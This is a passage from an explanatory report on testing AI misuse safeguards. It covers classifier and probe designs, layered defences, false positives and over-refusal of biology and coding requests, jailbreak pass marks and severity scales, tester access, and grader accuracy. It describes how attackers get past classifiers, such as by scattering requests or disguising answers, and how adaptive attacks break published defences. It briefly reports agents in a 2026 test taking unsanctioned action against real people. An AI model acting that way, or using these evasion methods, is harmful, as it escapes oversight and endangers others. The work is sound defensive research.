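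The programmer Simon Willison objected to the goal of the earlier contest, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. The jailbreaks in nine reports had drawn answers to more than six of the ten questions, with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model's answers.

Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model, only as an illustration, of why a project with many steps calls for a universal jailbreak. Based on their most successful red-teamer, they give an attacker a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a project is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. An expert who needs help with only one or two steps would have much better odds.

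### Cheaper classifiers that see the whole exchange

The original classifiers examined the request and the answer separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit this by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, or by having the model word its answer so that it looked innocent when read without the request.

These disguises made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another. Someone who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore get less help than an unguarded model would give. The researchers were not much reassured, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

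Their first remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request. It cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair. To save money, they then put a smaller classifier in front of it, so that only about 10% of traffic needed the exchange classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse of Google's models, traces this arrangement to a 2001 system for recognising objects in images.

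The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which uses the activations that the guarded model produces anyway. In simplified form, the probe computes

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. It measures how far the activations point in a learned direction, much as other researchers had done when they looked for refusal inside a model. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe of this kind needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

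When the probe's score is high enough, the system calls a separate classifier and combines the two scores. This happened for about 5.5% of traffic when Anthropic ran the system in the background on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025.

The table compares the four designs. A serious breach is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

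| Design | Computing cost, relative to the original design | Serious breaches | Red-teaming attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

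The savings are clear, but the security ranking is less certain. The difference between one breach in 198,000 attempts and two in 226,000 could easily be due to chance, and the designs did not all guard the same model. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and none found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four jailbreaks had done so against the original design.

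OpenAI also runs checks in sequence, starting with those that need less compute. In the systems that Cunningham and colleagues describe, OpenAI's first classifier screens for dangerous topics, such as biology, whereas Anthropic's screens for signs of a jailbreak. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers based on the model's activations.

### The safety margin

A developer that lowers a classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its thresholds low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this range of blocked requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

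For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malicious software | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until there are better ways to limit access to trusted users |
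| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs, studying malicious software | Allow, though some false positives occur |

Requests in the high-risk category are the hardest to judge from the text alone, because a criminal and a professional hired to test a network might send identical requests. A classifier usually can't verify who is asking or whether they have permission, but access programmes can supply some of that information.

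The boundary between the two dual-use categories depends partly on uplift, so it will move as other models become better at finding software flaws.

The safety margin also gives some protection against weak jailbreaks, because a technique that gets only slightly past the classifier will mostly unlock harmless requests. A universal jailbreak gets past the whole margin and unlocks the dangerous requests beyond it.

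### The cost of false positives

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others:

harmful requests blocked = 0.99 × 100 = 99

harmless requests blocked = 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000

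share of blocks that are correct = 99 ÷ 5,099 ≈ 2%

If the developer reduced the false-positive rate to 0.05%, the classifier would still block about 500 harmless requests, and about one in six of its blocks would be correct. Banning users after a single block would therefore mostly ban innocent people, so the developer needs to look for repeated blocks and other signs of misuse.

An average rate can also hide differences between subjects. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers hardly affected ordinary traffic, but they raised refusals of chemistry questions more noticeably. The problem was more extreme with Fable 5, which Anthropic launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier.

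Biology is hard to filter because legitimate research often involves dangerous material. For example, scientists developed captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Most of the improvement was for everyday health and education questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic also offers verified life scientists access to some of its models with looser safeguards.

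Programmers had similar complaints. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to Fortune (2026). After a reported jailbreak and the model's temporary withdrawal in June 2026, Anthropic added another classifier, which flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

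When a classifier wrongly flags a request, sending it to a weaker model is less disruptive than refusing it, since the user still gets an answer. This approach doesn't help people who need the stronger model for the work that the classifier blocks.

### Whether the layers fail together

The value of a second layer depends on whether it catches what the first one missed. Suppose two layers each miss 5% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past both is

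0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

Suppose two layers of protection each miss 5% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, 25 out of 10,000 harmful requests would get through both. If they fail on the same requests, 500 would get through, and the second layer adds nothing. An adaptive attacker pushes the system towards the worse result by searching for requests that both layers miss.

Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts from their red-teaming contest. Claude without safety tuning gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and safety tuning lowered this only to 14%. Adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it further to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards. The sample was fixed, so attackers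 could not adapt to each new layer.

Layers that rely on different evidence are less likely to fail together. The probe uses the guarded model's internal activity, whereas separate classifiers work from the text. When Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on past jailbreak attempts, the probe agreed less closely with a classifier than two classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

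Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, studied combinations more broadly. They started with 19 published attacks, chose five to represent the main types, and tested them against combinations of 15 defences. Some of the defences filter requests, some reword or add to them, and others filter answers. An attack counted as successful on a request if any of a fixed number of attempts worked. The researchers recommend three combinations for different needs:

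| Combination | Reduction in attack success | Change in usefulness on ordinary requests | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two request filters, a safety reminder and three answer filters | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds |
| Two request filters and two answer filters | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
| Two request filters that need less memory | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |

Their results also suggest that filters often miss the same attacks. Two of the answer filters, LlamaGuard and WildGuard, let through 33% and 29% of the previously successful attacks when used alone. If their errors were independent, about 10% would have got past both filters together, but 16% did. The comparison is rough because the figures are averages over several attacks and two models.

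The researchers measured these reductions on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which are old and easy to jailbreak. When they tried the three combinations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attack success still fell by 85% to 100%. The two larger combinations also blocked 7% to 8% of a set of harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones, and the smallest blocked 1.2%. Without the added defences, the models refused none of these requests.

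These tests probably overstate the protection against determined misuse. Each attack was a single message, and Luo and Han chose the attacks because they worked on undefended models. A real attacker could build up to a request over a long conversation, or design an attack around the filters. On the other hand, the study left out account-level measures, such as the stricter filters that some providers apply to users who repeatedly break their rules.

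### Raising the cost of an attack

In February 2026, UK AISI reported an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. One of Anthropic's designs puts a small classifier in front of an exchange classifier. Red-teamers in Anthropic's paid contest found no universal jailbreak for this design, but specialists working outside the contest found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

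One objection to these safeguards is that they slow down only less skilled attackers. The most capable attackers can keep working until they find a gap, while ordinary users put up with the false positives. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a member of UK AISI's red team expected attacks to become more complex wherever there were dedicated adversaries.

Anthropic accepts that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It aims instead to make successful ones "very costly and high-effort to produce", and to have other safeguards in place when one gets through. This is a reasonable goal if the main worry is a novice who wants help with a biological weapon, because the task is then mostly to slow down less skilled people.

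But novices can copy or buy jailbreaks that others have found, so the protection also depends on how quickly the developer can block a new technique. OpenAI has a team that responds to new jailbreaks at any hour, and Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was setting up round-the-clock monitoring of the channels where people report them. Developers can only block techniques they know about, so a misuser who keeps one private may be able to use it for longer.

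## Deciding what a test must show

If some jailbreaks will always get through, developers and regulators have to decide how much resistance is enough. The claim that a model is safe is too vague to set that standard, because a developer could defend it against almost any test result by choosing afterwards which attacks and answers count.

### From a usage rule to a testable claim

The UK AI Security Institute recommends five steps in the principles it published in February 2025. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute wants third parties to gather or check some of the evidence.

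The other steps in testing safeguards depend on first deciding what the test must show. A company's usage policy might forbid people to carry out cyberattacks with its model. UK AISI turns this into a requirement that safeguards prevent users from doing so. Because the requirement applies to the product rather than its users, a tester can check whether the product meets it. UK AISI also advises developers to specify which misusers they have in mind and what assumptions they are making.

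A tester would still need more detail. Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot is safe against biological misuse. The table gives an invented, testable version of that claim.

| Choice | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Harm | Help with making and releasing a dangerous pathogen, represented by 100 requests that biosecurity experts chose |
| Misuser | One person with no training in biology and less than $30,000 |
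| Effort | Up to 300 hours spent trying to get past the safeguards |
| Product | The public chatbot, with the model and safeguards in use on 1 December 2026 |
| Failure | One reusable technique gets answers to more than 25 of the requests, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give |

Every number here is a judgement, and changing one can reverse the result. For example, a chatbot that passes because a red-teamer took 350 hours to find a technique would have failed if the developer had allowed 400 hours.

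The product matters because one model can have several sets of safeguards. A good result for Claude Fable 5, for example, is no evidence about Claude Mythos 5, which lacks Fable's cyber safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends a separate judgement for each major way a company offers its model, and stricter requirements as the model's biological uplift grows.

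### Safety cases

A passed test is only part of an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers call the whole argument a safety case. It divides a broad claim into smaller ones until each has evidence that a critic can examine.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) notes that developers then relied largely on arguments that their systems couldn't do the harmful thing at all. That argument fails once a model can help with a weapon, and the safety case then has to rely on safeguards. In May 2025, UK AISI introduced an example of this newer kind of safety case in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which presents the paper by Clymer and colleagues.

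Their hypothetical developer claims that its model does not add more than a set amount of expected harm, T. To support this, it has to defend several narrower claims:

- The model can add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular path to harm.
- The test requests represent what those novices would ask.
- The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in the product.
- The red-teamers are more skilled than the novices, have at least the same resources, and earn large sums for succeeding.
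- The developer will fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk rise towards T.

To turn test results into an estimate of harm, Clymer and colleagues use an uplift model. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of serious attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how much time misusers are willing to spend. The integral is simply the average chance of success. The model's uplift is the difference between two such estimates:

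U = R(with the safeguarded model) − R(without the model)

The safeguards lower R by slowing the misuser down. Suppose a novice makes five requests a day, so 100 requests take 20 days on an unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success, and many novices will give up before then.

Suppose also that there are 20 attempts a year and each success does $1 billion of damage. Attempts succeed 1% of the time without the model, 5% with an unguarded model, and 1.5% with the safeguarded model.

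uplift, unguarded = 20 × $1 billion × (0.05 − 0.01) = $800 million a year

uplift, safeguarded = 20 × $1 billion × (0.015 − 0.01) = $100 million a year

Although these hypothetical safeguards remove seven-eighths of the added risk, a developer that had set T at $50 million would still have to withhold the model.

The method makes a developer state its assumptions, but nobody knows the true number of attempts or their chance of success. Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Several claims in their example, including the one about representative requests, rest on expert assessment alone. A developer can choose pessimistic values, but the researchers warn that too much pessimism could amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

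Whether a one-month deadline is short enough also depends on the type of harm. In one simulation, the risk took three months to pass the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices needed that long to use it, so a month was quick enough. It would be far too slow for an attack that someone could finish in two days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem. Their approach also works less well where there are many routes to the same harm, as in cybercrime, because a list of test requests can't easily cover them all.

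### Choosing a pass mark

The strictest pass mark is no jailbreak at all. A regulator that insisted on it would have to either ban every capable model or ignore its own rule, though the standard is simple and appeals to people who think a single failure could be catastrophic. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a UK AISI researcher reported that the institute's team had broken every frontier model it tested, although newer ones took much more work. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't cover how long a successful prompt takes to find or how much harm it allows, which a safety case needs to show.

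A more practical requirement is that skilled people find no universal jailbreak within a set amount of effort. This suits harms that take many steps, and testers can record the hours they spend. But "universal" is hard to define. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It set the threshold high partly so that a few badly chosen requests couldn't change the conclusion. In Anthropic's first contest, a jailbreak had to work on all ten questions.

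Both definitions can miss serious failures. FAR.AI's full test has 72 requests in each area, so a technique that got detailed answers to 50 questions about chemical weapons would not count as universal. Where a single answer could cause harm, a tester should count narrow jailbreaks too.

The limit on effort matters just as much, because a model can pass a test under one budget and set of methods and fail under another. In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after trying 1,500 combinations of known techniques. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks.

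A tester can estimate the cost of breaking a model and require a minimum, instead of fixing the effort in advance. People can then compare that cost with a misuser's means. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, it puts the cost at more than $14,000, if a jailbreak exists that its method could find. Clymer and colleagues' novice has up to $30,000, which covers even the higher figure. The comparison is loose, because FAR.AI's estimate assumes an attacker who already has its tools, and $14,000 is a lower bound.

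A larger problem is that only the first person has to pay to find a jailbreak, since others can copy it once it is published. Cost is therefore better evidence that safeguards are weak than that they are strong. Safeguards that cost $58 to break are plainly inadequate for dangerous subjects, while those that cost $14,000 may be adequate only until somebody shares the method.

Another option is to require that a model be no less safe than comparable ones. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an example safety framework to match the EU's code of practice, which includes a heading for "similarly safe or safer models". A sensible argument for this option is that if a misuser can already get the same help elsewhere, one more model with the same safeguards adds little risk.

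But this pass mark offers no protection if the comparable models are unsafe. Someone refused by one model can try another, so the weakest capable model largely determines what help is available, and every developer could pass by matching it. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a critical commentary on company policies, objects to a clause that lets OpenAI lower its own safety standard if a rival releases a riskier model first. Comparing a model only with its predecessor is an even weaker test, because a model can improve greatly and still be easy to break.

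Rankings also use different definitions of failure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores 54 models by the chance of a break in one attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on chemical weapons in November 2026. If attempts were independent, a misuser who made 50 would have about an even chance of at least one break (1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51). The single-attempt score is useful for comparing models, but a regulator can't tell from it whether anyone could get through a whole project.

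A model that refused everything would pass all of these tests, so a pass mark also needs a limit on false positives. For this reason, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. GovAI also recommends reporting false positives on harmless biology questions.

For a harm that takes months and many steps, the best of these pass marks is probably that testers find no universal jailbreak within a set amount of effort, provided that amount matches what the misuser the developer is worried about would put in. The pass marks based on comparison and cost are more useful for identifying models that fall below any reasonable standard.

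### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published a standard of that more modest kind, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, in July 2026. It covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as cyberattacks. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered combination of common jailbreak techniques reliably gets usable help.

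Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. They adapted the techniques instead of copying public prompts, because developers often block the exact wording of a well-known attack. Some techniques carry the harmful request, while others disguise it or make the model more likely to comply. The techniques can be combined into more than 100 million possible attacks, and testers take a sample of these.

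FAR.AI based the standard partly on defences that other developers already use in their products. If a model breaks under an attack that two rivals' models withstand, its developer can't plausibly argue that the problem is unsolved.

Passing proves much less. FAR.AI itself stresses that the standard sets a minimum and certifies nothing. Version 1.0 leaves out adaptive attacks, which repeatedly query a model and adjust to its replies. These attacks are more expensive but work better against the strongest safeguards. The tests also don't directly measure whether the answers are accurate or how much uplift they give. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition for selling to the public sector, or use it to decide which models deserve closer testing. The second use seems safer, because a buyer could easily mistake a pass for a certificate.

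### A scale for jailbreaks

Besides a pass mark for tests, the developer and the government need to agree on how to rate the severity of a jailbreak reported in a released model. After such a report led to Fable 5's temporary withdrawal, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step up is meant to be several times more serious than the last.

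Raters score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single software flaw | Many different tasks |
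| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Raters score capability gain, also called uplift, first. If it is zero, they stop scoring and give the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the total gives a provisional level, which raters may raise but never lower. They might raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

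Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a simple database attack of the kind found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

To illustrate the scoring, Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find the Log4Shell flaw. In December 2021 the capability gain would have been high, so raters would have gone on to the other axes. If the technique worked only on that one flaw, it would score 0 for breadth, which would lower its total. But under the draft, raters can raise the level when the output is itself a serious, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, as Log4Shell was.

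Other tools also find the flaw today, so the capability gain is zero and the scoring stops at CJS-0, even though the model's output is the same.

Zero is the right rating for the output, since a misuser gains nothing from it, but it is less clearly right for the jailbreak. A technique that gets a model to find a known flaw like Log4Shell might also get it to find one that nobody knows about, so raters would have to try the technique on harder targets before relying on the zero.

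The scale also suits cybersecurity better than other fields. A jailbreak scores high on capability gain only if its output helps experts as well as novices. This makes sense for computer crime, which has many skilled attackers. In biology the main worry is often that a model will help a novice do what only experts could do before, so a scale for biological jailbreaks would need a different first axis.

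### Who sets the baseline

A jailbreak's severity rating depends heavily on what counts as an existing tool. The draft mentions scanners, public attack software and "comparable publicly deployed resources". Raters could reasonably disagree about whether that includes a rival's chatbot, particularly one that would itself need to be jailbroken. If rival chatbots count, a single badly protected release could lower the severity rating of jailbreaks in every other model, even though misusers as a whole would be better off.

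A developer has an interest in a high baseline, because it makes jailbreaks of its own model look less serious. Anthropic had already argued in June 2026 that weaker models could reproduce what the reported Fable 5 jailbreak did. That may well have been correct, but someone outside the company should check such claims. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. These companies also sell or host AI models.

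The newsletter Resilient Cyber makes this objection, comparing the arrangement to software vendors maintaining the scoring system for their own flaws. Its author would prefer that an independent body take over the work, such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. The author is also a founding member of an OWASP project that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities.

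He also criticises the draft for ignoring where a model is used. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot and the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems would get the same rating, though the second could do far more damage. Software security had a similar problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), on which Anthropic modelled its draft. CVSS rates flaws from 0 to 10 without considering whether anyone is exploiting them, yet many organisations used the scores alone to decide what to repair first. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair rules with a method that considers more of the context.

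In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Like Anthropic's draft, it rates jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The proposal has wider backing than one company's scale, but the Forum's members are themselves AI developers. The Forum had acknowledged in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that thresholds for advanced cyber risks can be difficult to set.

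The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argued in June that the US government needs its own process for assessing how severe jailbreaks are and deciding how to respond. Such a process could use the developers' axes without accepting their baseline. Government testers could give the same task to other available models and check whether the jailbreak adds anything.

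## Running a test and reading its result

Two competent testers can check the same claim against the same pass mark and reach opposite conclusions. One may have had a week with the public product, while the other had months with the developer's help. They may also have tried different attacks or graded the same answers differently.

### What the tester can reach

The simplest approach is to open an ordinary account and attack the product without telling the developer. The tester then faces the same classifiers, account checks and bans as anyone trying to misuse it, and the developer can't prepare a special version for the test. A jailbreak found this way is hard to dispute because it worked on the product the public uses.

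A failed attempt is harder to interpret. The tester sees only a refusal, which may have come from the model, a classifier or a restriction on the account, and the developer may ban the account before the tester has learned much. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on the number of requests can leave testers with too little data for a statistically meaningful result. The safeguards also hide what the model could do without them. Because the model is already on sale when it is tested this way, people misusing it may find the same weakness first.

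Early access avoids that last problem. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a later test can still uncover flaws but misses the period when the developer can change the safeguards before launch. But early access is often short. UK AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's public contest of February 2025, every complete break came in the last two days, so a five-day test would have missed them all.

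With deeper access, testers can switch safeguards off or see how they score each prompt. A version of the model with no safeguards shows what a misuser would gain by getting past all of them, which testers need to know to estimate uplift. It is also the baseline for pass marks such as "half the detail an unguarded model would give". By switching off one layer at a time, testers can find which layer is stopping an attack. If they can see a classifier's scores, they can tell whether changing a prompt brought it closer to getting through, whereas an outsider learns only that the system blocked it again.

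Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes all of this in practice. The company gave both institutes prototype classifiers, models with different levels of protection, live classifier scores and internal documents about known weaknesses. The testers developed attacks on unprotected models, then refined them against increasingly strong safeguards. One of their universal jailbreaks led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of just blocking that technique. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave UK AISI similar help with GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent between May and August 2025, including access to its internal monitoring models. UK AISI said the work required this depth of access.

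Finding a break with so much help doesn't show that an outsider could have found it in the same time. But an outsider may be able to use the attack once someone has developed it, so testers should also try the finished attack on the public product, without the scores or the documents.

Deep access also creates risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that a tester who can examine classifiers learns how to get past them, and that this information could leak. Switching off safeguards can also cause harm during the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber test in which the institute gave AI agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters. The agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

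Charnock and colleagues sort testers' access to a model into three levels. At the first, testers can only send requests and read the replies, which the researchers consider adequate for a minor update or a low-risk model. At the second, testers also get substantial information about the model and some internal data, such as the probabilities of different words. At the third, testers can examine and retrain the whole model. The researchers suggest this level for a large jump in abilities, or when a release decision depends on the test result.

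### Who does the attacking

The cheapest attacker is a fixed list of prompts. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, runs a test of this kind. It first measures how often a system responds safely to plain requests, then applies publicly known jailbreaks and measures again:

resilience gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack

A system that went from 95% to 80% would have a gap of 15 percentage points. Every system gets the same prompts, so the comparison is fair, and anyone with the list can repeat it. But developers can train on a public list, or it may appear in a model's training text by accident. Scale Labs therefore keeps some of its benchmark's prompts private.

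A larger problem is that the list, even if kept private, can't adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured how much this matters by attacking 12 published defences with methods that adapted to each one. Some of the defences were designed to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email.

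The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. Under adaptive attack, the rates were above 90% for most of them. One method, which trained a model on examples of known attacks, let through 2% of attacks on a fixed test and 96% of adaptive ones. Two others, which relied on extra instructions to the model, let through as few as 1% on a fixed test and more than 95% under adaptive attack. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time, although in these tests the attacking program had access to each filter's confidence score.

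These results don't show that every safeguard is worthless. The researchers assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power and asked only whether a defence could be broken, not what resources that would take. Most of the defences were also academic methods that the researchers tested one at a time, while a large developer's product combines several layers. But the same defences did well on fixed tests and badly against adaptive attackers, so a good score on a fixed test is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined misuser. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about tests made up of single messages, because safety tuning often fails over a longer conversation.

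Human attackers are slower and more expensive than programs, but they find attacks that programs miss. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together broke all of them. This compares one program with a crowd, so it doesn't show that a typical person would do better than the program.

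The skill of the tester can matter more than the number of attacks tried. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together from the same techniques. On xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (about 6%) were universal jailbreaks in at least one area, compared with 385 (77%) of the expert's. Both sets did best in much the same areas, so the expert was mostly making better use of weaknesses that random search had already exposed. A random search can therefore identify a model's weak areas fairly well but badly understate how weak the model is.

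UK AISI often measures a model's resistance by how long its own experts take to break it. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute called this "a pretty rough metric". The time depends on which experts do the testing and what they have learned from earlier models. It can still reveal large differences. One model took his team about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. A tester who tried only biology would have greatly overestimated the model's overall resistance.

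For automated attacks, testers can measure the computation used instead of hours. *Risk Under Pressure*, from June 2026, proposes this because tests usually allow each attack the same number of requests, even though one method may need many times more computation than another.

Public contests and bounties bring in a much wider range of people. In Anthropic's experience, they produce many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle flaws that require deep technical knowledge. The prize affects what participants look for. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* ranks people by how many different target behaviours they break across its models and settles ties by speed, which encourages quick, easy breaks. Anthropic's prize for a universal jailbreak encouraged people to spend weeks on a single one. But an attacker who can sell a technique for more than the prize has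 little reason to report it.

A sensible test combines several methods. Fixed lists of prompts are useful for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness, and automated search is useful for trying many different attacks. But supporting a claim that safeguards withstand determined misuse requires skilled people who can see what failed and try something else.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

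Every attack success rate depends on a grader, the person or AI system that decides whether an answer counts as harmful help. Early studies often searched answers for common refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a successful attack. Others used software that detects toxic language, which can miss dangerous answers that are polite and flag rude ones that are useless. *JailMeter* (2026) found that researchers still use inconsistent standards, with some grading answers for toxicity and others for harmfulness.

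Most researchers now use a language model as the grader. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compares six common graders on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. One set had 400 answers, including refusals, from Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 under five kinds of attack. The other had 330 answers from GPT-4o mini under eight kinds of attack, and left out refusals, so it contained more doubtful cases. Five of the graders need a general-purpose language model to judge answers, and Mu used the same version of Qwen for all five, so differences between them came mainly from their methods.

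A grader called JADES, which breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each, did best on both sets. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongReject, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, came second with 89.5% and 93.0%. JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, did much worse.

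On the second set, people had labelled 73 of the 330 answers as successful jailbreaks. Mu's percentages imply these counts:

| | JADES | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the grader counted as successes | 77 | 85 |
| Correctly counted | 67 | 55 |
| Failures it counted as successes | 10 | 30 |
| Successes it missed | 6 | 18 |

JailbreakBench counted 85 successes, close to the true 73, but only because its errors partly cancelled out. More than a third of those 85 were actually failures. Its overall accuracy of 85.5% is only a little better than the 78% a grader would have scored by marking every answer as a failure.

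Mu's study is limited because both sets are in English, most of the models are old, and human labels contain mistakes too. The researchers who created JADES also created the first set, which might have favoured their grader, though JADES did best on the other set as well.

Grading errors can also change which model looks safer. If a is the true success rate, the rate that a tester measures is

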